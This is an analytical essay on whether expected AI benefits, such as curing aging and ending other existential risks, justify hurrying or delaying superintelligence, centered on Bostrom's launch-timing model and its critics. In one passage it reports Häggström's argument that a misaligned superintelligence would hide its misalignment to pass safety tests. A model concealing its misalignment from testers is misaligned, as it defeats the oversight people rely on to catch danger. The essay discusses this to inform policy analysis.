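# Whether expecting extreme benefits from AI should change priorities

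## The question, the people and the choices involved

Some of the people who build AI, govern it or fund work on global risks expect it to bring extreme benefits, and they disagree about whether that expectation should change their priorities. Suppose a foundation funds pandemic defense, such as air filtration, protective equipment and faster vaccines. Its director comes to believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human researchers, will exist within ten years. A vaccine platform due in fifteen years would then arrive at least five years after machines that could design a better one. But a pandemic in year six would still kill people whom superintelligence might have helped in year eleven. The same money might also do more good in making AI safe. The director has to decide whether to keep the current plan, fund different pandemic defenses or move the money to AI safety.

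### The two benefits

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI may pose such a risk. Other existential risks include engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

Some people hope that AI will greatly reduce those other risks. The usual reasons come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or help people settle space so that a disaster on one planet could not end the species. It would also reduce man-made dangers, especially accidents, because a more capable mind makes fewer mistakes and knows better when to take precautions. Bostrom conceded that the natural risks are comparatively small over the timescales that matter, so most of the benefit has to come from reducing the man-made ones. But superintelligence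 could also add to those. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) points out that it could lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, and that containing such a device could take extreme forms of surveillance and global agreement.

The other benefit is a cure for aging, meaning therapies that hold a person's yearly risk of death near that of a healthy young adult. Everyone would still die eventually, from accidents if nothing else, but at a constant risk of one in 2,000 a year, life expectancy would be about 2,000 years. People expect such a cure because they expect advanced AI to do most or all of the work of human researchers, so that medical research would speed up enormously and no longer be limited by the supply of trained scientists. The systems might also improve themselves. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing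 Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace that idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines able to make themselves smarter would find further ways to improve and far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that, not long after superintelligence emerges, technology would stop biological aging from limiting human lifespan. They explicitly assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and do not claim to give sufficient evidence for it.

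### Who decides, and what

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that one can construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone on the planet, and that building it is still one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself. He is one of the few people whose view on this can directly affect how fast AI arrives.

Heads of AI companies decide how much to spend on making systems more capable, how much on making them safe, and when to release them. Governments can speed up or hold back that work, and they also pay for public health and biomedical research. Philanthropic funders control much smaller sums but can move them quickly. Researchers on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers mostly decide how to use their own careers, as do biologists who study aging.

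The expectation of extreme benefits might change three choices, and it helps to keep them apart.

- How fast to build advanced AI.
- How to split money and talent between the risks from AI and the other existential risks.
- Whether to fund aging research, and which kinds.

Deciding one of these choices does not settle the others. Someone can want AI sooner and still keep every pandemic grant, or want AI much later and put more into aging research because AI won't be available soon to do it. The same belief can also support opposite decisions on a single choice. Expecting AI to cure aging gives people a reason to fund the research, because it implies a cure is feasible, but also a reason not to, because AI would find the cure anyway.

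### Background risk and transition risk

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on the kind of risk. Background risk, also called state risk, accumulates each year that humanity stays in its present condition. *State vs. step risk*, a short EA Forum reference entry, gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more probable by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. If the danger is 0.1% a year, the total risk over fifty years of waiting is about 4.9%. Transition risk, or step risk, is incurred once, when humanity passes to a new condition. The arrival of superintelligence is the clearest example. The length of the wait affects this kind of risk only through how people use the time.

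In the hopeful account, superintelligence ends much of the background risk but requires going through one risky transition. The EA Forum entry suggests that background risks tend to be natural and transition risks man-made, and infers that most of the danger lies in transitions because man-made risk is much larger. That inference is a bit hasty, because some man-made risks are also background risks. Each further year with large nuclear arsenals adds to the chance of nuclear war, and the same goes for laboratories that can engineer a pathogen. If the hopeful account is right, delaying AI would prolong exposure to these dangers.

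### Whose lives count

The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if we choose one way rather than another. The two views can disagree about whether to choose a policy that brings a cure for aging in 20 years or one that brings it in 150 years with a somewhat lower risk of extinction. Practically nobody alive today would live to see the later cure. On the person-affecting view that is a very great loss, and the earlier cure may well be worth the added risk. On the impersonal view survival matters much more than the date of the cure, because the people who might live in later centuries vastly outnumber the present population.

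So the person-affecting view tends to favor speed, but only up to a point. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that once people alive today have even a modest chance of very long lives, they have far more to lose in a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about existing people, and who thinks life extension fairly likely, should therefore be careful about accepting extra risk to get it sooner.

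### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a limited period. If the risk stays at 10% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 35%. If it drops from 10% to nearly zero after the first century, the chance is about 90%. People who expect a well-behaved superintelligence to remove most other dangers hold a version of this hypothesis, with AI as the cause of the drop. If the hypothesis is true, getting through the present period is more valuable, because a long and fairly safe future would follow. People who accept it can still disagree about whether hurrying is the way to get through.

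### Undercutting and outweighing

A funder who expects superintelligence may object to a pandemic project for two different reasons. The expectation undercuts the project if it makes the project worth less, because AI will solve the problem or make the plan obsolete. It outweighs the project if the project is worth as much as before but another project is worth more.

Superintelligence could undercut the fifteen-year vaccine platform by making it redundant. If the platform's benefits would have begun in year fifteen, and there is a 60% chance that superintelligence makes it redundant before then, it keeps 40% of its former value, which could still be plenty. A network that detects new pathogens from next year onward loses much less, because a good part of its benefit comes before any superintelligence does. The network can still be outweighed by a grant for AI safety that does more good per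 dollar.

The difference between work being outweighed and being undercut matters most to people who cannot easily switch. A foundation can move its money, so it has a reason to do so when other work is worth more. A virologist with twenty years of training may have nothing comparable to offer AI safety, so the greater value of someone else's work gives her little reason to stop. She would have a reason if her own work were undercut, because it would then be worth less.

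Expecting superintelligence can also make a near-term project worth more. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people now living might reach astronomical lifespans by staying alive through ordinary means until the breakthrough comes. If so, protection against a pandemic in the next ten years would possibly give each person it saves thousands of years of life, rather than a few decades.

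### How the question took shape

Early versions of the argument were about nanotechnology, especially "grey goo", self-replicating machines that would kill everyone on Earth. The satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* collects passages from some of them. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and concluded that some superhuman intelligence had to arrive very soon. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would reduce other risks. The nanotechnology war did not happen. That doesn't refute the reasoning, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the estimate of background risk, since a high enough estimate would justify almost any hurry.

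Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more careful statement in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared humanity to a person who does not age but can still die. Someone who kept a 15-year-old's death rate would still die eventually, and to live a million years would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fatal accident to nearly zero. Humanity, which has hydrogen bombs and biological weapons laboratories, is in the same position, and Yudkowsky saw nothing in the record of human institutions to suggest that they could reduce the risk that far. He thought smarter-than-human intelligence was "the way out of the high-mortality phase of the life cycle", but also "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

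Yudkowsky then asked in which order the dangerous technologies should come. He wanted safe AI before nanotechnology, because safe AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help them make AI safe. But he considered faster computers a net harm, because they make AI easier to build without making it any easier to build safely. He opened the chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it, though he added that they underestimate its possible good effects as well as its bad ones.

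In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included the point about order in a general principle, differential technological development, which calls for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because it would reduce the risk from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence to a comparable degree.

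The argument about order holds only if the additional years would not make AI much safer, as some invented numbers show. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction if humans face it alone and 1% if a superintelligence helps, and the transition to superintelligence carries a 20% risk in either order. Humanity then has a 79% chance of surviving both if AI comes first and a 72% chance if nanotechnology does. But if AI's later arrival gives people time to halve its risk to 10%, the chance with nanotechnology first rises to 81%, which makes it the safer order.

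Bostrom did not conclude that AI should come as soon as possible. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought the background risk in the world before AI was low compared with the transition risk, so faster hardware progress was probably bad on the impersonal view. The notes also include an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars but no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one step on the way from a star to such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is unlikely to be rogue AI, because an AI that colonized space would be as visible as a civilization that did. Something else would be destroying civilizations, probably before they develop AI, and background risk would be higher than Bostrom supposed. One commenter replied that an AI could destroy a civilization and then not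 colonize space. The objection also assumes that the hard step lies in the future, and nobody knows whether it does.

By 2020 the question had split into many smaller ones. Michael Aird compiled a list for the research group Convergence Analysis of "crucial questions for longtermists", people who give great weight to the long-term future. He asked how speeding up development affects existential risk, how far to prioritize AI and biological risk, whether safety work might itself accelerate AI, and when to spend money rather than save it. In a footnote he distinguished speeding everything up from changing which developments come first, a distinction that the argument about nanotechnology depends on. But the list covers little of the pandemic funder's problem. It has separate entries for AI and biological risk, and only one line, with no sub-questions, on how emerging technologies interact.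 Life extension appears only as something that might make totalitarian rule more dangerous.

### Four positions

Four positions now compete, and some of them are compatible with one another.

- Build advanced AI sooner, because each year of delay costs lives that it could save and adds background risk, a case that Bostrom examined in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.
- Put safety before speed, because a small cut in the risk of losing humanity's whole future is worth more than a much earlier start on the benefits, as Bostrom argued in his essay "Astronomical Waste".
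- Leave other problems to advanced AI, because it will either solve them more cheaply than people can now or make work on AI itself the better use of the same effort.
- Keep other work and reshape it, because the benefits may come late or not at all, and people have to survive until they do.

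## The case for building advanced AI sooner

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease. If advanced AI will one day prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay means about 62 million more people die. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI down causes deaths, and he called blocking an AI that would have prevented them a form of murder. But AI might also kill people, possibly everyone, and Andreessen's claim gives no way to tell how much of that risk is acceptable. Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

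Bostrom was answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will be dead within some decades. He thinks building superintelligence is more like bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made, because roulette suggests that people who refuse to play are safe. Without surgery, the patient will probably survive any given day, but the daily risks add up and will kill him within months. The operation could kill him, but if it works, he gains many years. Whether he should have it now or later depends on how fast he is declining and on whether a better surgeon will soon be free.

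Bostrom argues from the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view, which can favor far longer delays, for other work. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom puts average remaining life without it at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that a successful launch would lead to a cure for aging that keeps everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He regards this as conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds.

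Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Expected remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years with the launch and 40 years without it, so it is longer with the launch whenever x is below about 97%.

The general condition takes two more ingredients. Call the yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Without a launch a person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and with one (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. So launching raises the expected total if

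x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The highest acceptable risk from AI is very high only if the expected benefit is very large. If AI never cures aging and only extends people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the limit drops from 97% to 33%. It rises to 67% if all 60 years are also twice as good.

The case for launching sooner also depends on how many people would benefit. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. The average would then hardly change. Even if one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the average after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would be about 25%. Bostrom discusses at length who gains from an earlier or later date, but he treats the question of who would get more of the benefits as outside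 the paper's scope.

### How long to wait

In practice, developers can also launch advanced AI later, and safety research in the meantime may reduce the risk. But some people who would have benefited from an earlier launch will die during the delay. The best time to launch is when another month of safety work would save exactly as much expected life as another month of delay would lose.

Suppose the risk p falls at a rate of k a year. Waiting another small fraction of a year, h, affects each person alive in three ways.

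- The risk at launch falls by k × p × h. Since a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, that gains k × p × h/m₁ years.
- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds h years of ordinary life.
- With probability m₀ × h the person dies during the wait and loses a (1 − p) chance of 1/m₁ years.

The gains and the loss are equal when k × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p), which gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

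If the risk is already at or below this level, the best delay is zero. If it is higher, the best delay is the time safety work needs to lower the risk from its starting level p₀ to p, which is ln(p₀/p)/k years. When k is zero, the formula for p gives 97%, as in the simple model. Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximizes expected remaining years.

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50%, then at k = 10% the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.5 years. At k = 100%, it is best to wait until the risk is a little over 2%, which takes only about 3 years. At k = 1%, it is best to launch once the risk is below 69%. The starting risk is already below that, so it is best to launch immediately.

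Bostrom's own figures agree. His table gives 9.4 years for the first case, a shade less than 9.5 because he counts 10% as the fall over a whole year, which corresponds to k = 10.5%. A k of 100% is a fall of 63% a year, and the result of 3 years sits between his 3.9 years for a 50% fall and 1.7 years for a 90% fall. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
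|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model spotted the slip, and the formula bears him out.)

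The best delay is short if safety work achieves almost nothing, because waiting only lets more people die. It is also short if safety work is very productive, because the work finishes quickly. The best delay is longest when the risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily.

The rule doesn't postpone launch forever, even if next year's population also has 40 years left on average. It fixes a level of risk, and a year of safety work lowers the starting risk. So if the wait is three years today, it will be two years next year, not three again as another reader worried.

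The formula can also be used to compare the two extreme benefits, curing aging and ending other existential risks. Suppose there is a 0.1% yearly chance that an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war kills everyone before the launch, and that superintelligence would end this danger. That raises m₀ from 2.5% to 2.6% and shortens the 9.5-year delay by about four months. Even an extinction risk of 1% a year would only shorten the delay to about 6.8 years. In this argument, then, nearly all the reason to hurry comes from ordinary deaths and the hope of curing aging. The other existential risks add little unless they are far higher than most people suppose. Bostrom noted on LessWrong, however, that wars and pandemics short of extinction would also be devastating for existing people.

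### What the extra years are worth

So far a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this in several steps.

Discounting gives less weight to years that are further off. At 3% a year, the 40 years of ordinary life shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33. A successful launch is then worth slightly less than twice as much as ordinary life, down from 35 times as much. The risk limit for launching now or never falls from 97% to about 44%. So the most quoted number in the paper depends on people caring about the distant years of their lives as much as the near ones.

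Bostrom next supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which favors launching sooner. This effect is limited, because once the future is attractive enough, almost all that matters is reaching it. Making it a thousand times better then hardly changes the best launch date. If the gap in quality is large enough, discounting the future favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

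Bostrom also gives each extra year of life less value than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He uses a standard utility function with a curvature of 0.26, a middling value from health economics. This makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. The estimates behind that value come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying them to 1,400 years is somewhat speculative.

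The table adds these changes one after another, for a starting risk of 50%.

| Model | Delay if risk falls 10% a year | Risk at launch | Delay if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% | None |
| Discounting at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% | 29 years |
| Later life also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | None |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 8.4 years | 21% | 4.4 years |

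Bostrom concludes that the adjustments shift the answer about when to launch without overturning it. That is fair if safety work is productive. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same adjustments move the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again. His conclusion therefore depends on safety research going fairly well, and nobody knows how fast it would reduce the risk.

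One reader objected that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But it matters less than the reader thought. Making the lifespan endless in the undiscounted formula raises the threshold at k = 10% only from 19.4% to 20% and shortens the delay from 9.5 years to 9.2.

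### Priority to the worse off

An average hides large differences between people in the best time to launch. By the formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would do best with an almost immediate launch, even at 50% risk (again with k at 10%). Someone with a 0.5% yearly chance of dying would do best if the launch came in about 25 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

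Many ethicists hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favors an earlier launch, because the sick and the old cannot wait for a safer one. He thinks the argument also applies to people in poor countries, who have somewhat fewer years left on average even though their populations are younger.

The argument depends on counting the old as worse off, which is disputable. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. The young would then have the stronger claim, and the best date would be considerably later. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little to offer because it now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure would remove. He also cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much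 of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This is decent evidence that very old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value living past the age of 800.

### Fast to capability, then a pause

All this assumes that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety research always moves at the same pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the time before launch into a phase when nobody can yet build the system, followed by one when a developer has it but holds it back.

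He expects safety work to go much faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers can examine the actual system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. Progress then slows as the easy problems run out. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years with the finished system therefore cut the risk by almost half, compared with less than a quarter for five years of earlier work at 5% a year.

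If extinction risk starts at 50% and the system is five years away, the risk falls to about 39% by the time the system exists. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 20%. If the developer could skip the five years, the best plan would be to get the system at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. On these assumptions, launching five years earlier is worth six extra percentage points of extinction risk. Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for the general pattern of developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

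In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. It gets shorter if almost-finished AI makes the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build weapons. In the scenario just described, but with a starting risk of 20%, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause from about nine months to under four. A treatment for aging that arrived before the launch would make a longer pause worthwhile.

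Bostrom assumed these rates to show what an early burst of progress would imply. No one can measure them before such a system exists. If the burst were much smaller, there would be less reason to hurry. His plan also requires that hurrying does not undermine the pause, for example by starting a race in which no one is willing to stop.

Safety tests let a developer decide whether to launch or wait based on the results, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the developer starts with no idea which of seven levels, from 1% to 99%, the risk is. The developer tests the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% risk fails the test 20% of the time. A few such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

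Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In the scenario with five years of slow progress beforehand, it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, where the system already exists and later progress is faster, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly. The overall gain is below 4% in every scenario, partly because Bostrom made the tests rare and weak. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge base the launch decision on the results.

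### The death rate in the model

With m₀ at 1/40, the delay formula in Bostrom's paper implies that 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, or about 200 million in the first year. That is about three times the death rate given at the start of the paper, where 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The paper does not address this weakness.

The model's average of 40 remaining years of life is about right, but its constant risk of death has too many people dying early. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Only the average matters for choosing between building advanced AI now and never building it. But the best delay depends on how many people die during the wait, and at the start the model's number is roughly three times too high.

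With m₀ at 0.8% and the other values unchanged (a 50% starting risk and k at 10%), the formula gives a launch after 20 years at about 7% risk, instead of after 9.5 years at 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the delay increases from a few months to about 11 years. These delays are slightly too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. It could plausibly reach 1.2% in about two decades, and at that rate the delay from a 50% starting risk is about 16 years.

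The correction is smaller when future years count for less. With 3% discounting and a later life twice as good, a death rate of 0.8% lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to about 11. Still, the typical answer in either version moves from under ten years to ten or more. On the person-affecting view, there is still a real case against waiting fifty years, but the case against waiting fifteen looks much weaker than it does in the published tables.

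### Objections to the 97% figure

Much of the criticism on LessWrong was aimed at the claim that a 97% chance of killing everyone could be worth taking. One reader cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same in the model as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer it, because it leaves survivors who can have children.

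Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that building advanced AI would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He did not mean to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", and the model omits important considerations, including how benefits and deaths are distributed among people. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same.

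The reply is right about the logic of the model, but the misreading is easy to make because the table with the 97% figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The first deal also shows a gap in the model. Expected years of life are the same whether people die separately over decades or all at once with nobody to follow them, but most people think the second is worse.

Other readers pointed to outcomes the model leaves out. It counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, but one reader feared a permanent servitude worse than death, especially if a few powerful people controlled the AI. Another omission, however, favors delay. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

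### Leaving out future generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compared it to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. If people in earlier centuries had followed it, he argued, each generation would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

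Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and he thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies. He also said that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but said it is much more extreme to be indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy. He added that policies on nuclear waste and climate show some concern for later generations.

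One reader used Bostrom's basic model to test how much concern for later generations it would take to change the best time to launch advanced AI. The reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, people who consider only themselves would launch after 8 months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

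In the model, life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so a decade's delay reduces it only slightly for existing people, while the risk falls by two-thirds. This is probably the most damaging result for the case for speed. Someone who gives most of the weight to people alive today could still want a much later launch, unless safety work achieves nothing, in which case the delay would benefit no one.

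Some readers agreed with Bostrom. One argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that people on the forum tend to avoid taking this harm seriously. The same reader thought speculation about the distant future was too uncertain to outweigh that harm.

### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He repeats the complaint about future people and adds that the calculation mostly ignores what living people want. He suggests that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to a thousand, they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before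 anyone takes such a step.

He calls the paper a motte-and-bailey, an argument with a bold claim that impresses readers and a modest one to defend when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry to build advanced AI, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only existing people count.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made similar complaints on LessWrong, and Bostrom replied. He accepted that counting life-years leaves out some of what people want. He said that wanting one's children to live long favors a later launch, but wanting one's parents to live favors an earlier one, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out. On consent, he said that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still use an analysis of the odds. He found it plausible that people would quote the paper as a general endorsement of speed, and said he had no talent for staying on message.

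Bostrom's answer on consent works for a single patient, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making the choice for eight billion people. Their interests conflict, as his own account of the old and the young shows, so a good average outcome can't settle who may decide for everyone.

Häggström also argues, while discussing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence would probably know its situation and hide its misalignment. Bostrom's model assumes that more dangerous systems fail safety tests more often, so if Häggström is right, the tests would be much less useful than Bostrom assumes.

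### From the models to a policy

Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose when advanced AI is launched, as the models assume, and the available ways of slowing AI have side effects. A badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

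One LessWrong reader replied that several items on his list describe pauses that fail, and so give no reason to think that accelerating is safer. That seems right, but a government deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to consider how likely the pause is to fail and what would happen if it did.

Bostrom is relatively favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months, while the best pause in the example above was 1.3 years. He suggests that closely matched American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check compliance. Without such an agreement, developers could follow the first half of his slogan and have no time left to follow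 the second.

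## The case for putting safety before speed

Suppose a year of safety work lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by one percentage point, and that a successful launch would make life much better until some fixed date. If that date is 50 years away, waiting a year loses one year of better life and gains half a year on average through the lower risk. If it is a billion years away, waiting still loses one year but gains ten million. So a larger benefit can be a reason for more caution, as long as those it is meant for can still enjoy it after the wait. That is probably true of humanity as a whole, but not of people who die during the wait.

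### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from a premise that seems to favor speed. An advanced civilization could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and use the energy of its stars, which now goes to waste. He put the number of stars at about 10¹³ and assumed that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological people count, and ten billion live around each star, as he assumed, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

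Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone can cause or prevent last for years or decades. He thought utilitarians could simplify their whole aim to "Minimize existential risk!" He concluded that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. The huge number of lives lost per second of delay doesn't change this result, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction alike.

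People don't have to be utilitarians to accept this, but they do have to care about the distant future almost as much as the near future. Bostrom thought the argument could still hold with some discounting, but the discount rate would have to be very low. At 3% a year, the rate used in one of the models that favor speed, postponing everything by a year reduces its value by 3%, so improving humanity's chances by 1% would justify a delay of only four months.

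The argument also assumes that the future will be very long if humanity gets through the transition. The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in a paper described in Harris's *Summary*, that if existential risk is high, reducing it is less valuable than people think, because humanity might not last long anyway. At a constant risk of 10% per century, for example, humanity could expect about a thousand more years, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million. So Bostrom's figure depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level. But people who expect superintelligence to end the other existential risks already accept that hypothesis, so they can't easily use Thorstad's argument to oppose waiting.

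Bostrom was less sure what follows from the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive could survive long enough to benefit from settling space, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considered that a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. However, he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within current lifetimes below about 1%. If a breakthrough could give people billions of years of excellent life, even a 1% chance might be enormously valuable to them.

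People who hold the person-affecting view therefore want humanity to survive and also want to live long enough to see the benefits themselves. Bostrom said that they would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He tried to do so in his 2026 calculation.

### When to stop waiting

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't wait forever, because something other than AI could cause extinction before the launch. Let r be this yearly background risk, and suppose a successful launch reduces it to zero. As before, p is the risk from launching, and safety work lowers it at a rate of k a year.

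The delay formula from the case for speed still works if the yearly risk of extinction replaces the yearly risk of death. The best time to launch is then when

p = r/(k + r).

If r is 0.1%, k is 10% and the starting risk is 50%, the best time to launch is after about 39 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1%. On the person-affecting view, the same inputs gave a best launch time of 9.5 years.

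| Yearly loss that counts | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |
| Extinction, 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Extinction, 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Deaths of existing people, 0.8% | 7% | 20 years |
| Deaths of existing people, 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |

The two cases differ mainly over which yearly loss from waiting counts. On the person-affecting view it is the death rate, while on the impersonal view it is the risk of extinction, because people born after the wait can still enjoy the benefits. If the yearly risk of extinction were about as high as the death rate, the two views would imply nearly the same launch date.

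With r at 0.1%, launching immediately gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving. Waiting 9.5 years raises that to 80%, 20 years to 91%, and 39 years to 95%. The last 19 years of the longest wait add only four percentage points. At 62 million deaths a year, about 1.2 billion people would die in that time, some of whom an earlier launch might have saved. Twenty years is also about the best delay on the person-affecting view when the death rate is 0.8%, so a compromise would probably require either side to give up less than in the extreme examples.

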